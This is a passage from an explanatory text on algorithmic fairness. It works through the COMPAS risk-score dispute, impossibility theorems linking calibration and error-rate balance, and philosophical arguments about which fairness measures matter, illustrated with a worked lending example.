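| Lower risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, the tool had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. In Chouldechova's analysis of the same data, the odds of a higher-risk score among people who did not reoffend were 2.6 times as high for black defendants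 as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Northpointe replied that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races, at 63 and 59 per cent. It dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use" to people who work in criminal justice. A judge sees the score and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, but cannot know in advance which defendants will not. ProPublica answered that a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labelled dangerous anyway.

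ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they divided by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom the tool wrongly rated as higher risk were 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, and 37 per cent of the black defendants with a higher-risk score. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reply to Northpointe at one point wrongly describes the 45 per cent as a share of higher-risk defendants.

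The data have two defects. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had left out people they could not follow for two years, but only if those people had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the true positive rates barely change. The second defect is that the data measure reoffending by arrests, which miss many offences. Chouldechova points out that police solve only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If they catch offenders of one race more often, both sides' figures are misleading.

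### Chouldechova's equation

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in Broward County was no coincidence. Her argument needs only the table of outcomes. Suppose a lender has n applicants from one group, with a base rate of p, so that np of them would repay and n(1 − p) would not. Let TP be the number of approved applicants who repay and FP the number who default. Then:

- TPR = TP / np
- FPR = FP / n(1 − p)
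- PPV = TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing FPR by TPR gives p/(1 − p) × FP/TP. Replacing FP/TP with the expression in the last line gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions, whoever or whatever made them. For the lender with groups A and B, whose base rates are 60 and 40 per cent, it gives:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30
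- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.133

The two lines differ only in the base rate. If the lender keeps both the true positive rates and the predictive values equal across A and B, the false positive rate in A must be 2.25 times the rate in B.

Suppose the lender equalises error rates by giving B the rates that A already has. It must then approve 80 per cent of the 400 people in B who would repay, which is 320, and 30 per cent of the 600 who would not, which is 180. Of B's 500 approved applicants, only 64 per cent repay, compared with 80 per cent in A. The lender makes 100 extra loans that will fail, without approving any more of the people in B who would repay.

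The lender could instead keep the predictive values at 80 per cent and equalise only the false positive rates. B's rate cannot rise to 30 per cent, because even if the lender approved every creditworthy person in B, a predictive value of 80 per cent would allow it to approve only 100 defaulters, or 16.7 per cent of the defaulters in B. So A's rate has to fall to 13.3 per cent, and the equation then gives A a true positive rate of 36 per cent. More than half of the creditworthy people in A who were approved before would be refused. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the COMPAS data. With equal predictive values, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate would mean missing around 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffend. She suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let the predictive values differ.

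The equation allows one exception, though real lenders are not good enough at spotting defaulters for it to apply. A lender that approves no defaulters has a false positive rate of 0 and a predictive value of 100 per cent in both groups. Its true positive rates can then be equal too, even if it turns away many people who would have repaid.

### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a related result for scores at about the same time. They showed that a score can meet calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class for two groups only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers every method of scoring, including methods that use group membership or assign some scores at random.

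The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who would not repay and y the average score of people who would. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration fixes the total of all the scores in a group. If 100 people have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and 70 of them repay. Adding up over every score, the total for a group must equal the number of its members who would repay. For the lender, this means:

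- Group A: 400x + 600y = 600
- Group B: 600x + 400y = 400

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would repay must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other values of x and y would satisfy them.

When groups have equal base rates, a lender can always meet all three conditions by giving every applicant the shared base rate as a score, but that score would be useless for choosing among them. A more informative score may or may not meet all three.

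Demographic parity is not one of this theorem's conditions, although summaries often list it as one. It causes separate conflicts, which Kleinberg and colleagues discuss briefly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so calibrated scores cannot have the same average in two groups with different base rates. Equal error rates cause a similar problem for decisions. With a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups, the lender approves 60 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. The lender could have both equal error rates and equal approval rates only if it was as likely to approve defaulters as reliable borrowers, for example by choosing applicants by lottery.

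Demographic parity can coexist with predictive parity, however. If the lender approves 400 people from each group and 320 in each group repay, both measures are satisfied. But those 320 are 80 per cent of the creditworthy people in B and only 53 per cent of those in A.

### Calibration and one kind of error

A lender that cannot satisfy every measure might keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is possible. It measures errors by average scores, so equalising one kind of error amounts to meeting one of the two balance conditions. Its method assumes that nobody can improve the scores of the group with the larger errors, so it makes the other group's scores less accurate. It gives some randomly chosen members of that group the group's base rate as their score, regardless of their records.

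In the lending example, the calibrated scores of people who would repay average 0.74 in group A and 0.70 in group B. To close that gap, the lender would have to give a score of 0.6 to a random 30 per cent of A's applicants. The scores would still be calibrated, because 60 per cent of those applicants would repay. But with a cut-off of 0.7, the lender would refuse all of them, including some who had scored 0.9. The gap between the groups' future defaulters would also widen, because their average score would rise from 0.40 to 0.46 in A and stay at 0.20 in B. To close that gap instead, the lender would have to withhold the real scores of 97 per cent of B's applicants.

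Pleiss and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, no other calibrated method makes fewer errors than theirs, but they were unhappy with the result. They expected most practitioners to object to deciding by coin toss whether to use information about a person. The method failed with COMPAS because matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving each of them the white base rate. Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and they think the most useful improvement would be better data on the group with the larger errors.

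### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found more room by asking for calibration in the scores and equal error rates in the decisions. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not forbid this, because it applies both demands to the same scores. Suppose the lender uses only two scores in each group:

| | Applicants | Would repay | Score |
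|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 600 | 480 | 0.80 |
| A, refused | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |
| B, approved | 500 | 320 | 0.64 |
| B, refused | 500 | 80 | 0.16 |

Every score is accurate within its group. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the true positive rate is 80 per cent and the false positive rate is 30 per cent in both groups. The balance conditions still fail, because people in group A score higher than people in group B who have the same outcome.

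This arrangement works only if approved applicants in each group repay at or above the cut-off rate and refused applicants would repay below it. At the lender's original cut-off of 0.7, B's approved applicants would fall short. The lender could still find a solution by approving fewer people, but better data widen the range of solutions. With the information in its original scores, it could approve at most 60 per cent of creditworthy applicants instead of 80.

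Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found calibration incompatible with equal false positive rates on COMPAS data, but they were trying to equalise average scores rather than the decisions based on them. For a lending test, Reich and Vijaykumar used a national survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. The most accurate model approved 79.5 per cent of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1 per cent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 per cent of both groups, and the lender's losses rose by about 3 per cent. Leaving sensitive features out of the model led to lower approval rates for both groups, at 60.3 and 51.8 per cent, and higher losses.

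The method has to know each person's group, and it randomly changes some people's scores. It also leaves the predictive values unequal, which can cause trouble when a person makes the final decision. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) studied a decision-maker who sees both the tool's output and the person's group. Suppose the tool shows a loan officer only "approve" or "refuse", with equal error rates in both groups, and a loan makes money only if the chance of repayment is above 70 per cent. An approved applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying if they are from A and 64 per cent if they are from B. An officer who cares only about profit will lend to the approved applicants from A and reject those from B. Morgan and Pass proved that, apart from cases close to the two familiar exceptions, a tool with nearly equal error rates will always give some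 decision-makers a reason to treat the groups differently. Showing the officer calibrated scores removes this incentive, but the scores then differ between the groups for people with the same outcome.

### Nearly equal instead of equal

Few people would call a lender unfair because its error rates differed by one percentage point between groups. Chouldechova noticed that a small tolerance on predictive values allows a wide range of error rates. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) later used a computer to count the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, in whole percentages, that kept two groups within a given tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 percentage points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations when the groups' base rates differed by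 less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50 per cent.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. But the difference in base rates can still be fairly large compared with the tolerance. According to Morgan and Pass, the permitted difference grows with the square root of the tolerance, so, ignoring constant factors, a tolerance of 0.01 would not rule out a difference of 0.1.

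The lender can use this leeway without a new model by raising its cut-off to 0.9. It then approves 300 people from A, of whom 270 repay, and 200 from B, of whom 180 repay. Both groups have a predictive value of 90 per cent and a true positive rate of 45 per cent. The false positive rates are 7.5 per cent for A and 3.3 per cent for B, so every gap is below 5 points. This fits another finding by Bell and colleagues, that approving fewer people makes near-equality easier to reach. But the lender now turns away more than half of the people who would repay. A defaulter from A is also still 2.25 times as likely to get a loan as one from B, a ratio that a tolerance in percentage points hides when the rates are low.

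Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people a model could select within the tolerances. For predicting employment in New York, they found suitable selections of every size across four racial categories. For a Ukrainian-language exam, they found none that worked for both sexes, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart, at 4.3 and 10.7 per cent. This is probably because one rate is two and a half times the other. The search used people's actual outcomes, so it shows that suitable selections exist but not that a model could find them in advance. Finding selections that work for combinations of race and sex is harder still, because base rates differ at least as much between these smaller groups as between the larger ones.

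### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, found an equation for how much unfairness remains when the conditions do not all hold. It assumes that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome:

w₁g₁ + w₀g₀ + M = MSE × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

Here g₁ is the average score in A minus the average score in B among people who would repay, and g₀ is the same difference among people who would not. The weight w₁ is the share of all applicants who would repay, multiplied by the fraction of them from A and by the fraction from B, and w₀ is the same for people who would not repay. M measures miscalibration using the repayment rate in A minus the rate in B at each score, with more weight on common scores that both groups receive. MSE is the mean squared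 error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. For the lender's original calibrated scores, the mean squared error is 0.14. Group A makes up 60 per cent of the people who would repay and 40 per cent of those who would not, a difference of 0.2, so the budget is 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. M is zero because the scores are calibrated in both groups, and both weights are 0.12. The gap of 0.042 among people who would repay accounts for 0.005 of the budget, and the gap of 0.192 among people who would not repay accounts for the other 0.023.

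The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly from this equation. If both gaps and M are zero, the right-hand side must also be zero, which requires either a perfect score or equal base rates. If a lender gives 30 per cent of A's applicants a score of 0.6, as the method of Pleiss and colleagues requires, the gap among people who would repay disappears. But the mean squared error rises to 0.1525 and the budget to 0.0305, and the other gap now accounts for all of that budget. Similarly, when Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on COMPAS and other data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total.

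However, a small total does not prove fairness, because the terms can be negative, so a gap that favours A can cancel one that favours B.

The equation takes this simple form only for outcomes with two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an example with a continuous outcome where both calibration and balance hold, even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect. In lending terms, suppose the outcome is the fraction of a loan that a borrower will repay, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can detect only whether the fraction will be above one half, and it predicts 0.75 for people above and 0.25 for people below. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the people above one half and 10 per cent of those below, but within each half the two groups have the same distribution of outcomes. On average, people in A repay 0.7 of a loan and people in B repay 0.3.

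The predictions are calibrated, because in both groups people with a prediction of 0.75 repay 0.75 of their loans on average. They are also balanced, because anyone who will repay 0.6 of a loan gets a prediction of 0.75, whichever group they are in. Yet the model gives the same prediction to someone who will repay 0.55 of a loan and someone who will repay 0.95.

Real data are unlikely to be this tidy. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns under two further assumptions: A's share of borrowers only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases, and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The example breaks the second assumption because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point.

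### What the theorems leave open

These results prove that certain quantities cannot all be equal, not that a fair decision is impossible. Someone who thinks that only one of those equalities matters can still satisfy it. A lender or a court would not avoid the problem by giving up software, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to human judgements of risk.

The theorems also do not make every gap unavoidable, whatever its size. In ProPublica's table, the false positive rate for black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In Chouldechova's equation, the difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63. The higher true positive rate for black defendants contributes another factor of 1.38, which Northpointe's customers could have changed by using different cut-offs. The slightly higher predictive value for black defendants lowers the ratio, multiplying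 it by 0.85.

Mathematics cannot determine which measure to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice depends largely on what happens to people after the prediction. US federal courts use a risk score called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. A high score can bring a person help, so a false positive may matter much less than in a decision about jail.

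## Which fairness measures matter morally?

A lender that cannot satisfy two measures at once faces a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Early commentary on the theorems often assumed it does. ProPublica's journalists called calibrated tools like COMPAS "simultaneously fair and unfair", and computer scientists began writing about a "fairness tradeoff". In *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, Long (2020) objected that philosophers had not yet examined whether each measure reflects anything morally important. Several have since tried, mostly with invented cases simpler than lending or bail.

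### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven measures against a case in which nobody seems to have grounds for complaint. Each person receives a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

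Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B | Measure that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | Equal opportunity |
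| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | Equalized odds |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% | Predictive parity |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% | Accuracy parity |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 | Balance for the positive class |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 | Balance for the negative class |

The predictor also fails three other measures on Hedden's list. The argument runs as follows:

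1. The predictor is perfectly fair. It uses only the labels, which have nothing to do with the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better.
2. It violates ten of the eleven measures.
3. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure.

Fairness therefore requires none of these ten measures. Calibration within groups is the only one that holds in the example, because every label is accurate in both rooms. The two rooms have equal base rates, so the failures do not come from the conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved. They also do not depend on coins, and Hedden points out that the same thing could happen with any calibrated score for loan defaults if someone sorted the applicants into two rooms at random.

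Hedden's conclusion is about predictions. Hedden accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly, or use it in an unjust society, but thinks the best remedy may then be to change something other than the algorithm. For example, a city worried about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers could keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Hedden concedes that a company selling risk scores cannot change taxes.

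### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts that the argument holds for coins but denies that it covers most software. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by flipping the coin many times. Nobody can repeatedly release the same defendant and count the new offences, so tools like COMPAS estimate one person's risk from other people's records.

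Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One model uses only the customer's own driving record. The other uses the accidents of people who resemble the customer, for instance in age and sex, although the customer is not responsible for how those people drive. They think the second practice is wrong unless something outweighs that, because it does not treat the customer as an individual. Large benefits might justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which equalized odds could test.

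This shows at most that Hedden has not ruled out equalized odds. A driver who objects to paying for other people's accidents would probably still object even if the insurer misjudged men and women equally often. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* also repairs the coin case. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all coins in a batch have the same weighting, and someone labels each coin by flipping others from its batch. The labels now depend on data about other coins, but the predictor still seems fair.

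Another reply is that Hedden's rooms are not like races. Hedden agrees that society does not oppress people for being in room A, and that a room does not affect how a coin lands, but says that one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary. That is correct for a measure meant to apply to every pair of groups, but a measure could still be necessary between groups with a history of injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a proposal of this kind by Lazar and Stone, in which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Hedden's case does not refute this proposal, because nobody could improve the coin predictor, even though it is wrong twice as often in room B. A lender's model could be unfair by Lazar and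 Stone's standard if the lender has never collected good data on a minority.

### Does fairness require calibration?

Hedden's case leaves open whether fairness requires calibration. The argument for requiring it is that a score should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Kleinberg and colleagues made this argument, and Elzayn and Goldin repeated it in 2026.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that calibration cannot guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups. In the lending example, 140 of the 200 people in B with a score of 0.7 would repay. Suppose 100 of them are long-standing renters, of whom 85 would repay, compared with 55 of the other 100. The score of 0.7 is then right for the 200 as a whole but too low for the renters among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on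 which group one compares them with, and the definition of calibration does not specify the right group. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, since for any other predictor one could define a group made up entirely of its mistakes.

Multicalibration checks many more groups, but someone still has to choose them. A defender of calibration could say that race and sex should be included because people have long suffered discrimination on those grounds. That seems a good answer, but it relies on the kind of social history that Hedden's rooms example leaves out.

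Fleisher also offers a counterexample. A city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black owners. Missing a house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap by comparison, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. The score is not calibrated, because a 10 means a higher chance of lead in a Black owner's house, yet no owner has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that a 10 for every house is an instruction to treat them all, not an estimate of risk. If so, fairness may require estimates to be calibrated, but a system that gives instructions can be fair without calibration.

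### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

Long offers a simple model for choosing a threshold, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a lender gains $300 when a borrower repays and loses $700 when a borrower defaults. If p is the probability of repayment, a loan is worth making when 300p is greater than 700(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.7. If mistakes cost the same in two groups, a fair lender uses the same threshold for both.

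In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. The $300 and $700 figures do this because they leave out what the loan is worth to the applicant. Long's model can include harms to applicants, and he accepts different thresholds where a mistake does more damage to members of one group. The case for a different threshold then depends on that damage, not on the group's base rate.

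The lender with groups A and B used a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, and 30 per cent of future defaulters in A got loans, compared with 13.3 per cent in B. This difference in false positive rates comes mostly from applicants far below the threshold. B had 550 applicants with a score of 0.1, of whom 495 would default. The lender refused them all, which kept B's rate low. Suppose 500 of those 550 people never apply and the lender treats everyone else as before. Only 150 future defaulters remain in B, and 80 of them get loans, so B's false positive rate rises to 53.3 per cent.

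Economists and lawyers call this infra-marginality. Marginal applicants are those close to the threshold, and how the lender treats them shows what standard it applies. Error rates also count the infra-marginal applicants, whose cases are clear. Hedden traces the idea to Ayres's (2002) work on policing and credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with bringing it into the debate on algorithms. In their view, the least promising applicants that a fair lender approves from A and B are equally promising. Hedden's coin predictor also applies the same standard to both rooms, but it makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there all have a chance of heads close to 0.5.

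Critics of this defence point out that the distributions of risk depend on what a lender records. If credit files say little about people in B, many reliable borrowers in that group will get middling scores, and the lender will refuse them under the same threshold it applies to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that this is "evidentiary unfairness", because someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay has trouble showing it when the available data make them look like their neighbours. Long agrees that a calibrated score can be unfair if it exposes people to a higher risk of error than necessary. Infra-marginality therefore explains how error rates can differ under a fair threshold, but it does not show that any particular lender's scores are good enough.

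### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long imagines a teacher who marks the final papers of two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to A papers | 2 | 4 |
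| A papers in the section | 20 | 10 |
| Share of A papers marked B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong mark as an A student in section 1. Long thinks that Filbert has a complaint about the mistake but not about his section, and gives this argument:

1. A higher false positive rate in one's own group gives one no reason to wish to belong to the other group.
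2. If an inequality gives the members of a group no such reason, they have no complaint of unfairness based on it.
3. If no member has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is weaker where group membership has shaped the evidence. The premise is plausible for Filbert because the teacher uses one standard, so his paper would get the same mark in either section. Setting chance aside, the rates can differ only if the A papers in section 2 were harder to recognise. But if the teacher learned what an A paper looks like from students in section 1, who had all been to the same kind of school, Filbert might wish he had gone to that kind of school too. In lending, a reliable borrower from group B might have had a fuller credit file if born into group A, and so would have a reason to prefer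 being in A.

In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) establish conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, a concept from economics meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's position. Under those conditions, unequal error rates give somebody a reason to want to change groups.

Long's other argument is that if unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would always give some reason to treat the group with the higher base rate more leniently, or the other group more strictly. The teacher would have a reason to raise marks in section 2, which seems absurd. Suppose also that officials gave defendants with a high risk of rearrest money instead of jailing them. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, and to equalise the rates officials would have to make the money harder for them to get.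 This argument is harder to reject because it does not depend on what Filbert should prefer.

Long also tries to explain why equal error rates look fair. If a lender knew exactly who would repay but could afford to lend to only some of them, it should hold a lottery, which would give reliable borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan. A real lender does not know who will repay, so it cannot offer reliable borrowers equal odds without applying different thresholds to people who look equally risky.

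### Hellman on belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) reaches a more favourable view of error rates by asking what each measure is for. Predictive parity helps people decide what to believe, while fairness is usually about how they act. Hellman gives the example of a doctor who recommends rabies injections for a baby after a bat has been in the house, even though the baby is almost certainly not infected, because a mistake would be fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

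On Hellman's view, therefore, a loss of predictive parity is not unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Its fairness to men depends on whether its mistakes lower their marks, raise them, or do both equally.

Long defends calibration with a case in which the mistakes all go in the same direction. A score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60 per cent for black defendants, and judges who do not know this detain everyone with an 8. Black defendants with that score then have a 40 per cent chance of being detained needlessly, twice the chance for white defendants. Hellman's exam example treats the direction of the mistakes as decisive, so it is compatible with Long's conclusion about this case, and the two accounts are closer than their conclusions suggest.

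Hellman would compare the balance between the two kinds of error across groups. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. A court that struck this balance differently for Black and white defendants would be valuing their liberty differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Babic and Johnson King (2025). They say that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat different error ratios as initial evidence that this care is unequal.

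The lending example shows why unequal ratios are only initial evidence of unfairness. In group A, the false positive rate is 30 per cent and the share of reliable borrowers refused is 20 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. In group B, the figures are 13.3 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.67. The lender used one threshold and gave every mistake the same weight, yet these ratios make it seem stricter about bad loans in B. Using the number of mistakes instead of the rates gives a ratio of 1 in both groups, with 120 errors of each kind in A and 80 of each kind in B. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios are not unfair in themselves, because they also depend on base rates. They are a reason to check whether the data are biased or the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice.

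### What differences in base rates mean

Much of the disagreement about fairness measures is about the base rates of 60 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. Fleisher mentions a framework by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) that separates the "observed space" of recorded data from the "construct space" of the facts behind them. In this framework, fairness measures reflect different assumptions about how well the data match the facts.

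Someone who trusts the labels will conclude that 400 people in B would repay and 600 would not. This person will consider calibrated scores and a single threshold fair, and will see no cause for concern in the lender's approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent. The philosopher Benjamin Eva goes further, arguing that the average scores of two groups should differ by as much as their base rates, since it would be unfair to treat the groups as equally risky when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that not everyone shares this intuition. Airports screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers pose less risk than others, and many people think the screening is fair because everyone goes through it.

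Someone else may suspect that the labels are wrong. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by pointing to arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan of the US Supreme Court suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. Similarly, if 200 people in B whom the lender recorded as defaulters had only paid late, the true base rates would be equal, and the lender's scores would be too low for B even though they looked calibrated. The proper remedy is a better label. If the lender cannot get one, equal approval rates may be a reasonable substitute, because an accurate lender would have approved both groups at the same rate.

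A third person may accept that only 400 people in B would repay but blame past discrimination in jobs and schooling. Better labels will not help here, because the forecast is right. The question is whether the lender may act on a difference that injustice created. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, irrespective of traits such as race. If actual repayment is what justifies getting a loan, this principle points to equal opportunity. If only differences that would exist without the injustice can justify it, and the groups would not differ without that injustice, the principle points to demographic parity.

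Demographic parity can harm the people it is meant to help. If the lender approves the 500 applicants with the best scores in each group, B gains 100 loans, but 70 of the new borrowers would default. A loses 100 loans, and 70 of the applicants who lose out would have repaid. Someone who blames past injustice for the difference between the groups might therefore prefer grants, or loans on easier terms, to equal approval rates for ordinary loans.

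Which measure an egalitarian theory supports can also depend on the circumstances. Fleisher cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that in a just society, equality of opportunity takes priority over improving the position of the worst off. Fleisher reads Rawls as reversing that order where injustice already exists. Two followers of Rawls could therefore choose different measures for the same lender because they disagree about how unjust their society is.

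### Measures as evidence

Fleisher concludes that no statistical measure is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but that any of them can be evidence of it. Similarly, fingerprints on a weapon are useful evidence to a detective, even though a murderer may wear gloves and an innocent person may have handled the weapon earlier. Hedden also allows that violations of the ten rejected measures may be evidence of unfairness, though the strength of that evidence depends on facts about the population.

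In Fleisher's procedure, an investigator asks which moral principles apply and what is known about the setting, works out what results a fair system would produce there, and compares them with the actual results. Suppose a website gives people credit scores to help them judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair site should give Black and white users equally reliable information, so miscalibration would be a warning sign. Unequal false positive rates would not be a warning sign if the groups repay at different rates, because a fair, calibrated score would also produce unequal rates.

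Fleisher thinks the evidence counts against COMPAS overall. Calibration is some evidence in its favour, but the higher false positive rate for black defendants outweighs this because false positives can lead to needless imprisonment. The argument is stronger against the criminal justice system than against the tool. Given the difference in rearrest rates, any calibrated but imperfect tool would probably have a similar gap in false positive rates, so the gap is weak evidence of how well Northpointe designed its own. It does show that black defendants who pose no danger are more often harmed by the system's mistakes, and Fleisher attributes the difference in rearrest rates to unjust social conditions.

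Treating a measure as evidence also changes what to do when a system fails it. Officials could equalise the false positive rates by raising the risk scores of white defendants, but every black defendant would be as likely to go to jail as before. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence without changing its cause.

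## Does fairness cost accuracy?

Removing the cause of an unequal outcome can take years, and a lender cannot do it alone. It can change its own decisions straight away, for example by approving equal shares of both groups. A common objection is that this makes the decisions less accurate. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) finds versions of this objection in Google's advice on AI regulation and in a 2023 call for research from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The mathematics behind the objection is sound, but it compares the best possible decisions on one chosen measure. Real systems rarely make the best possible decisions or use a perfect measure.

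### Why a constraint cannot raise the best score

A lender that could choose the most profitable of all possible decision rules cannot make more money by considering only rules with equal approval rates across groups, because those rules were already among its options. Similarly, someone looking for the cheapest flight cannot find a lower fare by ruling out flights before noon. Requiring equal approval rates lowers the lender's profit unless one of the most profitable rules already meets the requirement.

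Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best decision rules when the decision-maker knows each person's risk. Their example is bail, but the argument also applies to loans. As in Long's model, the best rule without a fairness constraint uses the same cut-off for everyone. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 1 unit, that cut-off is a 50 per cent chance of repayment. Any other rule either refuses some loans that would make money on average or grants some that would lose money on average.

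Under demographic parity, the best rule approves the same share of each group, starting with the most promising applicants, which usually means a lower cut-off for one group. Equal false positive rates also usually require different cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that the conflict generally remains even if the groups have the same average risk, because one group may have more people at the extremes.

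### The cost in the lending example

The lender with groups A and B approves 600 people from A and 400 from B. Suppose it switches to 500 from each. The 100 people it drops from A have a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and the 100 it adds from B have a 40 per cent chance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: repaid, defaulted | 480, 120 | 420, 80 |
| B: repaid, defaulted | 320, 80 | 360, 140 |
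| All repaid loans | 800 | 780 |
| All defaults | 200 | 220 |
| Net value (repaid minus defaulted) | 600 | 560 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 78% |

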